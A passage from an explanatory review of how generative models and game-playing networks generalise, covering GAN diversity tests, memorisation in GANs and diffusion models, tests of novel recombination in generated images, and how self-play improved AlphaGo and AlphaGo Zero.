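Limits on the discriminator prevent it from recognising every training picture, but they also mean it can miss a lack of variety in the generator's output. Suppose the discriminator had to be one of a million fixed yes/no tests, such as whether a picture is mostly dark. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 88,000 random real pictures are enough to give a 95% probability that, on all the tests at once, the share of "yes" answers is within one percentage point of the share for real pictures in general. A generator that produced only those 88,000 pictures, equally often, would then be almost impossible to tell apart from the real distribution using any of the million tests.

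Arora and colleagues prove the equivalent for neural networks. If the discriminator has p weights, a generator can come within ε of a perfect score with a support of roughly

p × log(p/ε) / ε²

pictures, up to a constant factor. The support is the set of pictures that the generator can produce with non-negligible probability. Giving the discriminator more training pictures does not help, because its size is what limits it.

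The theorem also implies that if no discriminator of this size can tell the generated pictures from a large enough training set, none can reliably tell them from new real pictures either. This is a weak form of same-source generalisation, and it could be enough to make the pictures look realistic to people. But it does not guarantee variety. A generator can lack variety without copying anything, because the small set of pictures it produces need not come from the training set.

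### The birthday test

The theorem shows that a small support is possible, not that it occurs in practice. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested this with the birthday paradox, the fact that among 23 people the odds are better than even that two share a birthday. If a generator can produce n equally likely pictures, the probability of finding at least one duplicate in a batch of s pictures is

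p ≈ 1 − exp(−s²/2n)

The more varied a generator's pictures are, the larger a batch has to be before duplicates appear. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of pictures, used a computer to select the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any were duplicates. They repeated this with new batches. They looked for near-duplicates because a generator's output varies continuously, so two pictures will hardly ever match in every pixel.

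Arora and Zhang trained several GANs on CelebA, which has about 200,000 portraits. For DCGAN, a widely used early design, a batch of 400 contained duplicates at least half the time. With s = 400 and p = 1/2, the formula gives n = 400²/(2 ln 2), or about 115,000 pictures. Arora and Zhang use the rougher estimate n ≈ s², which gives 160,000. A batch of 640 contained duplicates 90% of the time, for which the formula gives about 89,000. All three estimates are smaller than the training set.

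ALI, another GAN design, needed a batch of 1,000 for even odds of a duplicate. That suggests it can produce about 720,000 distinct pictures, or a million by the rougher estimate, which is several times the size of the training set but far fewer than the number of possible pictures of human faces. Mixing three generators, which Arora and colleagues had proposed as a remedy, gave the same result as a single DCGAN.

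On CIFAR-10, Arora and Zhang tested each class separately. A batch had to contain 500 aeroplanes before the odds of a duplicate were better than even, but only 50 cars. By the formula, a batch size of 50 means the generator could produce about 1,800 different cars, fewer than the 5,000 in the training set. The training images closest to the duplicates looked quite different from them, so the generator's lack of variety was not caused by memorising the training set.

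The test can underestimate how many different pictures a generator can produce. If a single picture had a probability of 10% and the rest were spread over billions of others, a batch of 20 would contain that picture at least twice about 61% of the time. The estimated support would be tiny, although the true one was huge. Such a concentration would itself be a fault, so a low estimate indicates a problem either way. The result also depends on what the checkers count as a duplicate. They should count only near-identical pictures, because CelebA shows only about 11,000 people, and even 400 real portraits would contain about seven pairs showing the same person.

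Arora and Zhang also varied the size of the discriminator and found that the estimated variety grew roughly in proportion to it before levelling off, as one would expect from the theorem. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) later reported that a new design had a variety three times the size of its training set. But that training set had only 20,000 faces, so the estimate of 60,000 pictures is lower than Arora and Zhang's for DCGAN.

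### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is a severe lack of variety in a generator's output. A mode is a cluster of similar examples in the data, such as all the pictures of one digit. Strictly, mode collapse means that the generator produces only a few kinds of picture, or even just one, while mode dropping means that it leaves out some of the kinds in the data. Many papers use the terms interchangeably.

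The objective makes this failure possible because, for any fixed discriminator, the generator does best by always producing the picture with the highest score. Suppose half the training pictures show cats and half show dogs, but the generator produces only cats. The best discriminator gives every dog a score of 1 and every cat a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3. Dogs would score much better, but the gradient depends only on how the score changes near the pictures the generator already makes. If the score doesn't rise steadily as a cat is gradually changed into a dog, the generator may never learn to produce dogs. It may also switch entirely to dogs, after which the discriminator lowers their score and the cycle begins again.

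*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) changes the objective to prevent the generator from staying near only some of the real pictures. In the classic version, the discriminator scores real and generated pictures separately, so the generator can improve its score by moving all its pictures just across a single boundary. The new version uses an earlier idea, the relativistic loss, which depends on the difference in score between a generated picture and a real one. This in effect puts a boundary near every real picture, so the generator has to cover all of them to do well. The paper also adds two penalties that keep the discriminator's score from changing steeply near real and generated pictures.

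They tested the change on pictures that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. With both penalties, GANs trained on the classic objective produced 693 of the combinations, and those trained on the relativistic objective produced all of them. With only the penalty for real pictures, training failed under both objectives. Mode collapse in GANs is therefore avoidable. But producing all 1,000 combinations is not evidence of novelty, since the training source contains every one of them.

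### What happens with little data

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2, then a leading design, on subsets of a collection of 70,000 faces. They measured the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the features that an image classifier computes for real and generated pictures. A lower FID is better. The runs began alike, with the FID falling, but at some point it began to rise, and this happened earlier with fewer training pictures. This differs from what the theory about finite training sets predicts, which is that a GAN trained on very few pictures would copy them.

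The cause was overfitting in the discriminator. Its scores for training pictures and generated pictures grew further apart, while its scores for real faces held back from training moved closer to those for generated ones. The theory predicts this for an unrestricted discriminator, which rejects everything outside the training set. But the generator did not copy the training pictures. The gradients it received came to depend on only a few features, so it could produce nonsensical pictures without getting a worse score.

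*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) reports a similar result for artificial data with 1,024 numbers per example. GANs trained on smaller sets generated examples that were farther from the training examples.

Karras and colleagues addressed this problem with a form of data augmentation that altered every picture, real or generated, just before it reached the discriminator. The generator then had to produce pictures that matched the real ones after both had gone through the same random changes. With ordinary augmentation, the generator would imitate the altered pictures, so a GAN trained on rotated faces would produce rotated faces.

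This works only if the changes leave the original distribution recoverable. If every picture is turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random, nobody can tell from the results which way up the originals were. But if 20% of the pictures are left alone, 40% of upright faces stay upright and 20% end up in each of the other positions. Only upright faces produce these proportions, so the generator has to make upright faces. Karras and colleagues found that unwanted changes were unlikely to leak into the generated pictures as long as each change was applied with a probability below about 0.8.

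Their method, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), sets this probability automatically. The probability starts at zero. Every four batches, the program checks what share of training pictures the discriminator classifies as real. A share above 80% is treated as a sign of overfitting, so the program raises the probability slightly. If the share is below 80%, the program lowers the probability. The table shows results for networks trained from scratch. The kernel inception distance (KID) is similar to FID but more reliable for small data sets, and lower is again better.

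| Data set | Training pictures | FID without ADA | FID with ADA | KID × 1,000 without ADA | KID × 1,000 with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in works of art | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 19.37 | 7.40 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 5.13 | 3.55 | 1.54 | 0.66 |

On CIFAR-10, ADA and further tuning improved the best published FID from 5.59 to 2.42. But when Karras and colleagues trained on 140,000 pictures (the 70,000 faces and their mirror images), every kind of augmentation they tried was harmful. With 2,000 faces, the augmentation probability rose past the safe limit and the FID eventually got worse, so the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) slightly overstates the result when it reports that ADA stopped overfitting even on small data sets.

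These scores measure realism and variety, but they cannot rule out copying. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that outputs its training pictures unchanged. With 1,000 training faces, ADA had the same FID as this generator.

### Searches for copies

The simplest test for copying is to find the training picture nearest to each generated one. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 to show that their network had not memorised its data. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) shows how this test can miss a copy. Measured pixel by pixel, a mirrored copy of a training face can be farther from the original than a different face in the same pose.

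They therefore started from a real picture y and searched for the random list z that minimises the squared distance between the generator's output G(z) and y. If the generator has memorised its training set, it should reproduce training pictures more accurately than held-out pictures from the same source. The table gives the gap between the median errors on training and held-out faces as a share of the held-out error.

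| Generator | 128 training faces | 1,024 | 8,192 | 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLO (no discriminator) | 97% | 76% | 18% | 4% |
| Autoencoder with a discriminator | 90% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| DCGAN | – | – | – | 2% |
| Progressive GAN | – | – | – | 2% |

The first two methods explicitly train the generator to reproduce training pictures, and with up to 8,192 faces they clearly memorised some of them. With 26,000 faces, a statistical test found no significant gap for any of the four methods, including these two. Webster and colleagues conclude that overfitting is undetectable in pure GANs. But they could not train pure GANs on the smaller sets, so the comparison does not show that a discriminator prevents memorisation.

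A generator can also reveal its training data without reproducing any one picture. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists*, tested whether generated faces resemble particular people in the training set. They trained a separate network to recognise 8,631 people, including everyone in the GAN's training set, but using different photographs. Then they generated about 17,000 faces and had this network name the closest match for each. On average, each person should come up twice. They flagged anyone who came up more than 20 times as a probable member of the training set. These are the results for StyleGAN:

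| People in training set | Training pictures | Flagged people who were in it | Expected from guessing | Share of its people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 24.6% | 0.35% | 56.7% |
| 111 | 40,000 | 69.5% | 1.29% | 36.9% |
| 220 | 80,000 | 75.5% | 2.55% | 16.8% |
| 440 | 160,000 | 42.9% | 5.10% | 2.7% |
| 880 | 320,000 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 0.3% |

With 220 people in the training set, the test flagged 49 people, 37 of them correctly. With 880, it flagged 21, three of them correctly, where guessing would have found two. The number of pictures grew along with the number of people, so the table cannot separate the effects of the two.

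A large and varied training set did not protect people who appeared in it too often. In another run, 80 people had 300 pictures each and 2,000 others had 20 each. The 80 made up 56% of the people flagged, compared with less than 1% expected from guessing. After a certain point, longer training made the test more accurate without improving the FID, so early stopping could reduce the leak.

These faces can show a person from the training set in a pose, light and expression not found in any of that person's training pictures, so the GAN has generalised to new poses but not to new people. Webster and colleagues add that ruling out such overfitting is much harder than detecting it, since a better recognition network might have found more matches among the 880.

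*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes memorisation caused by overfitting from memorisation caused by the data distribution. The second kind may explain why a GAN trained on photographs of towers in the 2019 study produced recognisable pictures of the Eiffel Tower. If many of the photographs show the Eiffel Tower, a generator that had learned the distribution perfectly would also produce it. A generator can therefore produce near copies even when it has learned the distribution, although they can still be a problem for privacy or copyright.

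### Where GANs stand in 2025 and 2026

Most image generators now use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many steps. GANs still have the advantage of producing a picture in a single pass, and newer training methods have made them easier to use. R3GAN, designed by Huang and colleagues, does without many of the tricks that StyleGAN2 needed. It reached an FID (lower is better) of 2.75 on 256 by 256 pixel images of faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

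GANs are still used in medicine, where data are often scarce. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate time-lapse images of embryos from limited data. Copying would be a serious problem here because a generated image could reveal something about a real patient. GANs trained on 26,000 faces showed no detectable copying, but that is little reassurance for a much smaller medical dataset, especially one with many images of each patient. *Statistical Mechanics of Min-Max Problems* (2024) still lists how the amount of training data affects GANs' ability to generalise as an unresolved question.

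## Image generators asked for what the training set lacks

A generated picture can differ from every training picture and still be typical of the training distribution, as a new face from a face generator usually is. To test whether a generator can go beyond that distribution, researchers must know what its training pictures lacked and look for that in the output.

### Arithmetic with pictures

A GAN's generator receives random numbers called a latent code, and the set of all possible codes is called the latent space. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained DCGAN on about three million photographs of bedrooms and then changed the code gradually. The output changed smoothly, and every picture along the way looked like a plausible bedroom. In one series, a room without a window slowly gained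 a huge one. If the generator had stored separate pictures, the output should have jumped from one to the next.

They also trained the network on faces and did arithmetic with the codes. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) spells out the best-known example:

man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses = woman with glasses

Each term on the left is the average of the codes for three generated pictures, because single pictures gave unstable results. The subtraction leaves a direction in latent space that roughly means "add glasses", and it works on women as well as men.

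This shows that the network organises faces in a useful way, but it is weak evidence of novelty. The training set held about 350,000 faces from the web, which almost certainly included women with glasses. A few attractive pictures also do not show how often the method fails. Smooth transitions do not guarantee variety either, since DCGAN later produced repeated images in the birthday test. A better experiment would remove every woman with glasses from the training set and then try the arithmetic.

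### Unseen numbers and combinations

In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) ran experiments of this kind on simple computer-made pictures. They trained GANs and variational autoencoders, a kind of autoencoder that can generate new pictures. In each training set they fixed one property, such as the number of dots, and let the others vary. Each set had 100,000 to a million pictures, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the results.

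| Training pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Always six dots | Four to nine dots |
| Always three objects | Typically two to five objects |
| Discs that are 30% or 40% red | Most often about 35% red |
| Discs that are 30% or 90% red | Two separate groups, around 30% and 90% |

No training picture had seven dots or a disc that was 35% red, so these outputs are new. But the seven-dot pictures are mistakes by the standard of same-source generalisation, because every training picture with dots had exactly six, and a generator that had learned its source would always draw six.

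New combinations of familiar parts make a more useful test. Zhao and colleagues used pictures of three handwritten digits, which can form 1,000 numbers from 000 to 999, and trained generators on 10 to 160 of them. With only 10 or 20, the generators reproduced those numbers and almost nothing else. With more, they still produced the training numbers but added more and more new ones, and about 100 were enough to make a substantial share of the output new.

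The same pattern appeared with coloured discs that varied in size, position and share of red. For the discs, only the number of different combinations of these features mattered. Using a network with 3 million or 24 million weights, or halving or doubling the number of training pictures, made almost no difference.

In a third test, each training picture showed two objects, and one pair of shapes appeared in only about a quarter of the available colour pairs. With four shape pairs and four colour pairs, the generator rarely or never gave the restricted shapes a new colouring, but with nine of each, it gave them all the colourings almost equally often. The recurrent networks trained on SCAN commands likewise did better with actions that had appeared in many contexts during training.

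These experiments show that generators can produce combinations that the training source never produced. They do not show that a generator can distinguish combinations that are impossible from those that are merely missing from the data. Zhao and colleagues warn that some combinations should stay absent, and give the example that swans are not black. However, black swans do exist in Australia. A collection of photographs with only white swans would look the same whether black swans were impossible or the photographers had never been to Australia.

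### Moving, zooming and recolouring

Real photographs have properties that can be varied by degrees, although they have no list of permitted combinations. *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (Jahanian, Chai and Isola, 2019) tested how far a trained GAN could shift, enlarge or recolour its own pictures. Most of the tests used BigGAN, which generates pictures in the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

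To find a direction for zooming, they took a generated picture G(z) and enlarged its centre with an ordinary image operation. They then looked for a vector w such that the picture

G(z + αw)

was as close as possible to the enlarged one, where α sets the amount of zoom. They fitted w on 20,000 codes and used the same vector for every category. BigGAN's weights stayed fixed, so it could only use what it had already learned.

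The method worked within limits. Moving a daisy down made the generator fill the space above it with sky, and moving it up made the generator fill the space below with grass. The method could zoom in on a dog only until the face filled the frame, and it could not rotate a pizza. One colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, presumably because nearly all the fire engines in the training photographs are red.

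Jahanian and colleagues tested this explanation on a sample of categories by comparing how much a property varied in the training photographs with how far they could change it in generated images. All the correlations were positive, from 0.28 for sideways shifts to 0.59 for brightness, but the R² values were only 0.08 to 0.35. The variety of the training data therefore affects these limits but does not fully determine them.

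StyleGAN could make a face green without changing its structure, although its training set had no naturally green faces. This result seems to go beyond the data, but it can also count as a new combination of faces and colours, both of which the network had learned. StyleGAN could combine them because its latent space kept colour fairly separate from shape. In BigGAN, changing the colour tended to change the subject as well, for example by turning a dormant volcano into an erupting one.

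Adding shifted, enlarged and recoloured pictures to the training set widened the range of changes the generator could make to handwritten digits. This supports the link between variety in the training data and that range, but the added pictures supplied some of what the training set had lacked. The same approach did not produce realistic changes to CIFAR-10 images.

### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

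The same question is easier to analyse in diffusion models. During training, the computer adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to estimate the original by minimising the squared error. The noise ranges from faint to strong enough to hide the picture completely. To generate a picture, the computer starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the clean picture, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and repeats this with less noise each time.

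For a finite training set, one can write down the estimate with the lowest possible training error. If the training pictures are x₁ to xₙ and the noisy picture is y, it is the weighted average

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Training pictures close to y get large weights, and the weights become more unequal as the noise falls.

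Suppose there are only two training pictures, each a single pixel, one black (0) and the other white (1). The current noisy value is 0.6. If σ is 1, either picture could easily have led to this value, and the best estimate is 0.52. If σ is 0.1, the white picture is about 22,000 times as likely as the black one, and the best estimate is 0.99995. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that moving towards a training picture raises that picture's weight, which strengthens the pull towards it, until the output is a copy.

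A perfectly trained diffusion model therefore has the same fault as the ideal GAN. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) contrast this with classification, where a network can fit its training set perfectly and still be right about new examples. To produce new pictures, a diffusion model must fall short of minimising its training error, and it must do so in a way that makes those pictures sensible.

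### Different training faces, the same new face

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) directly tested how much a diffusion model depends on its particular training pictures. They split a collection of face pictures into two non-overlapping sets, trained a network on each, and generated images with both networks from the same random noise.

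With up to 100 faces per set, each network produced near copies of its own training pictures. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training pictures but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same face, and it did not resemble the closest pictures in either set. Copying cannot explain this, because the networks shared no training pictures. The agreement is stronger evidence of same-source generalisation than a low test error.

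But two networks with the same architecture can agree because they make the same mistake. To look for such mistakes, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 pictures of plain discs that differed in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, and the brightness of the disc and of the background. An ideal denoiser would remove all faint noise except what matched one of these five changes. The trained networks also kept some wave-like patterns along the edge of the disc and in the background.

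These patterns reflect the network's inductive bias, which suits photographs better than discs. In another experiment, the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way. The rearranged faces contain the same information, but the network did substantially worse on them because neighbouring pixels no longer came from the same part of the face.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli tried to predict the new pictures themselves. Their theory relies on the fact that a convolutional network's output at each pixel depends only on a limited area around it, and that the network applies the same rule at every position. They worked out the best denoiser under these two restrictions. It compares each small patch of the noisy picture with patches from anywhere in the training pictures, rather than comparing whole pictures.

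Distant parts of the output can then draw on different training pictures. The result is a mosaic in which each pixel takes its value from the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Because the patches overlap, neighbouring parts have to be consistent with each other.

Their smallest example has two training pictures, one all black and the other all white. An unrestricted perfect denoiser could produce only these two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the restricted one can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide qualify, because six of the nine pixels in every patch match the centre, but a single black pixel on a white background does not. The restricted denoiser can therefore produce a very large number of new pictures from the two it was trained on, but no shades other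 than black and white.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks. The formula requires no training, but they measured the patch size for each stage from the trained networks. On four data sets of small pictures, the median r² between the formula's pixels and the networks' was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of denoising, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the number of legs elsewhere in the picture cannot affect what is drawn in any one part.

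The match was weaker for a network with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. The median r² was 0.77 on 100 CIFAR-10 samples. The perfect copying denoiser reached 0.48 on the same pictures, so a moderate value is easy to get. Where the theory predicted a loose mosaic, the network with attention often seemed to produce a coherent object. How it does this is unexplained, which matters because many diffusion models include attention. For purely convolutional networks, though, the theory is unusually good evidence that novelty can come from recombination alone.

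### The interval before copying begins

Large networks have enough capacity to copy their training pictures, but they usually don't. To investigate why, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed networks during training on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

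The networks learned to generate good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. They began copying later, after roughly 300 steps for each picture in the set, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and almost 10 million for 32,768. Early stopping between these two points gives new faces of good quality. Networks that were twice as wide reached both points in about half the time.

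Copying began later for larger training sets even when every step used the whole set, so more frequent repetition of each picture in small sets does not explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the function that the network has to learn. The perfect copying denoiser changes abruptly between one training picture and the next. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth approximation of it is close to the right denoiser for the whole source. The abrupt details take longer to learn when there are more training pictures.

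Marion and Wu confirmed the proportional delay on CIFAR-10, with training sets of 2,048 to 16,384 pictures. They think it largely explains why large diffusion models do not copy, because with enough data the copying would start only after any reasonable training run had ended. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), by contrast, calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise. These positions are compatible, since a model can avoid copying without having learned the right distribution. Marion and Wu separate novelty from fidelity for this reason, and note that a model producing pure noise would be perfectly novel. In their view, the remaining open question is what a model learns before it starts to copy.

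*Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the interval is less clean than it looked. The study repeated the comparison of networks trained on separate sets of 1,024 faces each, but followed it throughout training. The networks' outputs at first became more alike, then began to diverge while the error on new faces was still falling. As they diverged, generated faces could take on features of their nearest training faces, although fewer than one in a thousand was a copy by the usual criterion. Stopping training at the lowest test error is therefore too late if the aim is to keep the training faces private.

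*Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) found a related effect in much larger models trained on ImageNet. The models removed moderate noise more accurately from training pictures than from new ones, and the gap grew with longer training and larger models. With more training, the models' intermediate estimates while generating a picture also became more biased towards the training set, but no less similar to new pictures. A generator can therefore become more dependent on its training data while getting better at imitating the source.

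### What kind of novelty the generators produce

The evidence is strongest for recombination. The digit and shape experiments show it for properties that people can name, and the mosaic theory shows it for small patches of pixels. Generators can also change a property beyond its usual range, as when BigGAN moved a daisy away from the centre, but they soon reach a limit that depends partly on how varied the training pictures are.

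None of these experiments shows a generator producing a new kind of element, such as a shape not made up of familiar parts. They were not well suited to finding one, because Zhao and colleagues counted combinations of shapes and colours from a fixed list, and Jahanian and colleagues chose the changes in advance. The results do not rule out such novelty, but it would be difficult to recognise, because almost any picture is a recombination of familiar parts if the parts are small enough, and every picture is if the parts are single pixels.

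A fairer test needs a way to judge whether the new picture is right. Marion and Wu suggest giving text-to-image models a description that was absent from training and judging how well the pictures match it. Such a description would be hard to find for a model trained on a large part of the internet's captioned pictures.

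## AlphaGo and what self-play adds to human games

Go is a clearer test of generalisation than pictures, because every game has a winner. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Nobody can find the best move in Go by checking every continuation. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives 250^150, or roughly 10^360, possible games. A strong program therefore has to evaluate positions it has never encountered.

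### Training on human games, then on self-play

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained DeepMind's program AlphaGo in stages. They began with a policy network, which takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. It learned to predict the move the player had chosen in each of 29.4 million positions, taken from 160,000 games by strong players on the KGS Go server.

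On a million positions held back from training, the network's top-ranked move matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. The match on the training positions was 60.4%, so there was little overfitting. This is same-source generalisation, and the network learned to predict the players' moves, including their mistakes. In matches, AlphaGo used a smaller network that was about 55% accurate because it was more than ten times as fast.

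In the next stage, a copy of the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training changed the weights in proportion to

z × (gradient of log p(move))

where p(move) is the probability that the network had given to a move it played, and z is +1 if it went on to win and −1 if it lost. This makes every move in a won game more likely, including the bad ones. But good moves occur more often in won games, so over 1.28 million games the errors largely cancel out.

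The new network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to imitate people, although the two had the same architecture. Without looking any moves ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

### The value network that memorised its games

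AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained one on complete KGS games, labelling every position with the game's final result. The network memorised the outcomes of its training games, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on the test positions.

It could do so because the positions were strongly correlated. Each game supplied about 180 positions, each differing from the previous one by a single stone, and all of them had the same label. The 29.4 million positions therefore contained only 160,000 separate results. Most stones stay where they are once played, so a distinctive pattern from the opening is usually still on the board a hundred moves later. A network that has linked this pattern to a win for Black will predict the correct result for the rest of that game without evaluating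 who is ahead. That link is unreliable in a new game, where the pattern will be missing or the other player may win.

The policy network learned from the same games but had less opportunity to use this shortcut, because the move it had to predict changes from one position to the next.

The remedy was a new data set of 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. To make each example, the computer picked a random point in the game and let the imitating network play up to it. It then made one random legal move and let the stronger self-play network finish the game for both sides. It kept only the position after the random move and the result of the game.

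| Training data for the value network | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each of 30 million self-play games | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The number of positions hardly changed, but the number of separate games rose almost two-hundredfold. The gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, even though training went through the new data about fifty times. This gap is a better measure of generalisation here than the drop in test error, because self-play games may be easier or harder to predict than human ones.

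The repaired network also passed a modest test of distribution shift. Silver and colleagues trained it only on self-play, then used it to predict the winners of human expert games. Its predictions were consistently more accurate than the average result of 100 quick simulated games from the same position.

### How much of the strength comes from search

During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. The other is a bonus proportional to

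P / (1 + N)

where P is the probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. A move with a probability of 40% starts with a bonus forty times that of a move with 1%, but after 39 visits the two bonuses are equal. The search thus begins with moves that people would play and gradually turns to less likely ones.

When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate of the position with the result of a rollout, in which a fast, crude policy plays the game to the end. It uses this average to update the value of every move on the path to that position. After the simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

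Silver and colleagues measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing parts and playing the resulting versions against each other. They compared the versions using Elo ratings, in which the higher-rated player's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where gap is the difference in ratings. A 200-point gap gives the higher-rated player about a 76% chance of winning.

| AlphaGo on a single machine | Elo rating |
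|---|---|
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Search with policy and value networks | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Search with policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |

The European champion Fan Hui had a rating of 2,908. By the formula, the policy network alone would beat him about once in 3,000 games. The network was probably also weaker than the players it had imitated, who ranked from 6 to 9 dan on the server. Crazy Stone, a program ranked 6 dan there, had a rating of 1,929.

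The version with 2,416 points learned only from human moves. Search made it about 900 points stronger than imitation alone. The value network, the only part trained on self-play, added another 474 points, enough to win about 94% of games against the version without it. Each part's share of the gain depends on the order in which one adds the parts, so this is not the only way to divide the credit.

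The policy network trained by self-play was stronger than the one trained to imitate human players, but it made the full program weaker. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more good options to explore, whereas self-play trained the network to focus on a single best move. In the finished program, the network trained on human games supplied candidate moves, and self-play helped train the program to evaluate the positions they led to. A version running on many machines, rated 3,140, beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones.

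### AlphaGo Zero

A later program did without human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and a single network with random weights. The network outputs both the move probabilities p and an estimate v of the winner. To choose each move in self-play, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, and the share of visits that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π. After the game, training lowers

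(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term brings the estimate v closer to the actual result z. The second makes the network's probabilities more like those of the search, and the last is weight decay.

Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move leads to good positions and spends 60% of its visits on it. Training then moves the network's probability towards 60%, so the next search starts with a better guess and can look further. Repeating this lets the program play better than it did in earlier games. The new information comes from the rules, which determine who has won at the end of every game.

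After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program with a similar design that used human data as well as self-play.

| Program | Network alone | Network with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (single machine) | 1,517 | 2,890 |
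| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 3,055 | 5,185 |

These ratings come from two tournaments, but they are roughly comparable because the version that beat Fan Hui scored 3,140 in one and 3,144 in the other. Without lookahead, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as the entire system that beat Fan Hui, so it must have learned a great deal that applies to new positions. Search added 2,130 points during play, and it had already helped to train the network by supplying the target probabilities.

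Some of the improvement from 1,517 to 3,055 came from better architecture. To separate the effect of architecture from that of self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human moves from KGS. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training. This result is the clearest evidence that self-play adds something that imitating these games does not, although AlphaGo Zero also used search to produce its training data.

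AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, which Go players call joseki, and later favoured variations that professionals had not known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

### What the size of the game proves

Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements. Roughly one in a hundred is legal, which leaves about 10^170 positions. AlphaGo's 30 million training positions are less than one in 10^162 of these. An optimist can therefore say that the program could not have looked up its moves, and that it beat strong players with knowledge that applies far beyond its training examples.

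The first half of this argument rules out a lookup table but not much else. Almost all legal positions are scatterings of stones that no sensible game would produce. There are even more possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, about 10^1,888, yet a network that recognises new handwritten digits after training on 60,000 examples shows only same-source generalisation. The kind of generalisation a match demonstrates depends on how much its positions resemble those in training, and a count of legal positions does not measure that.

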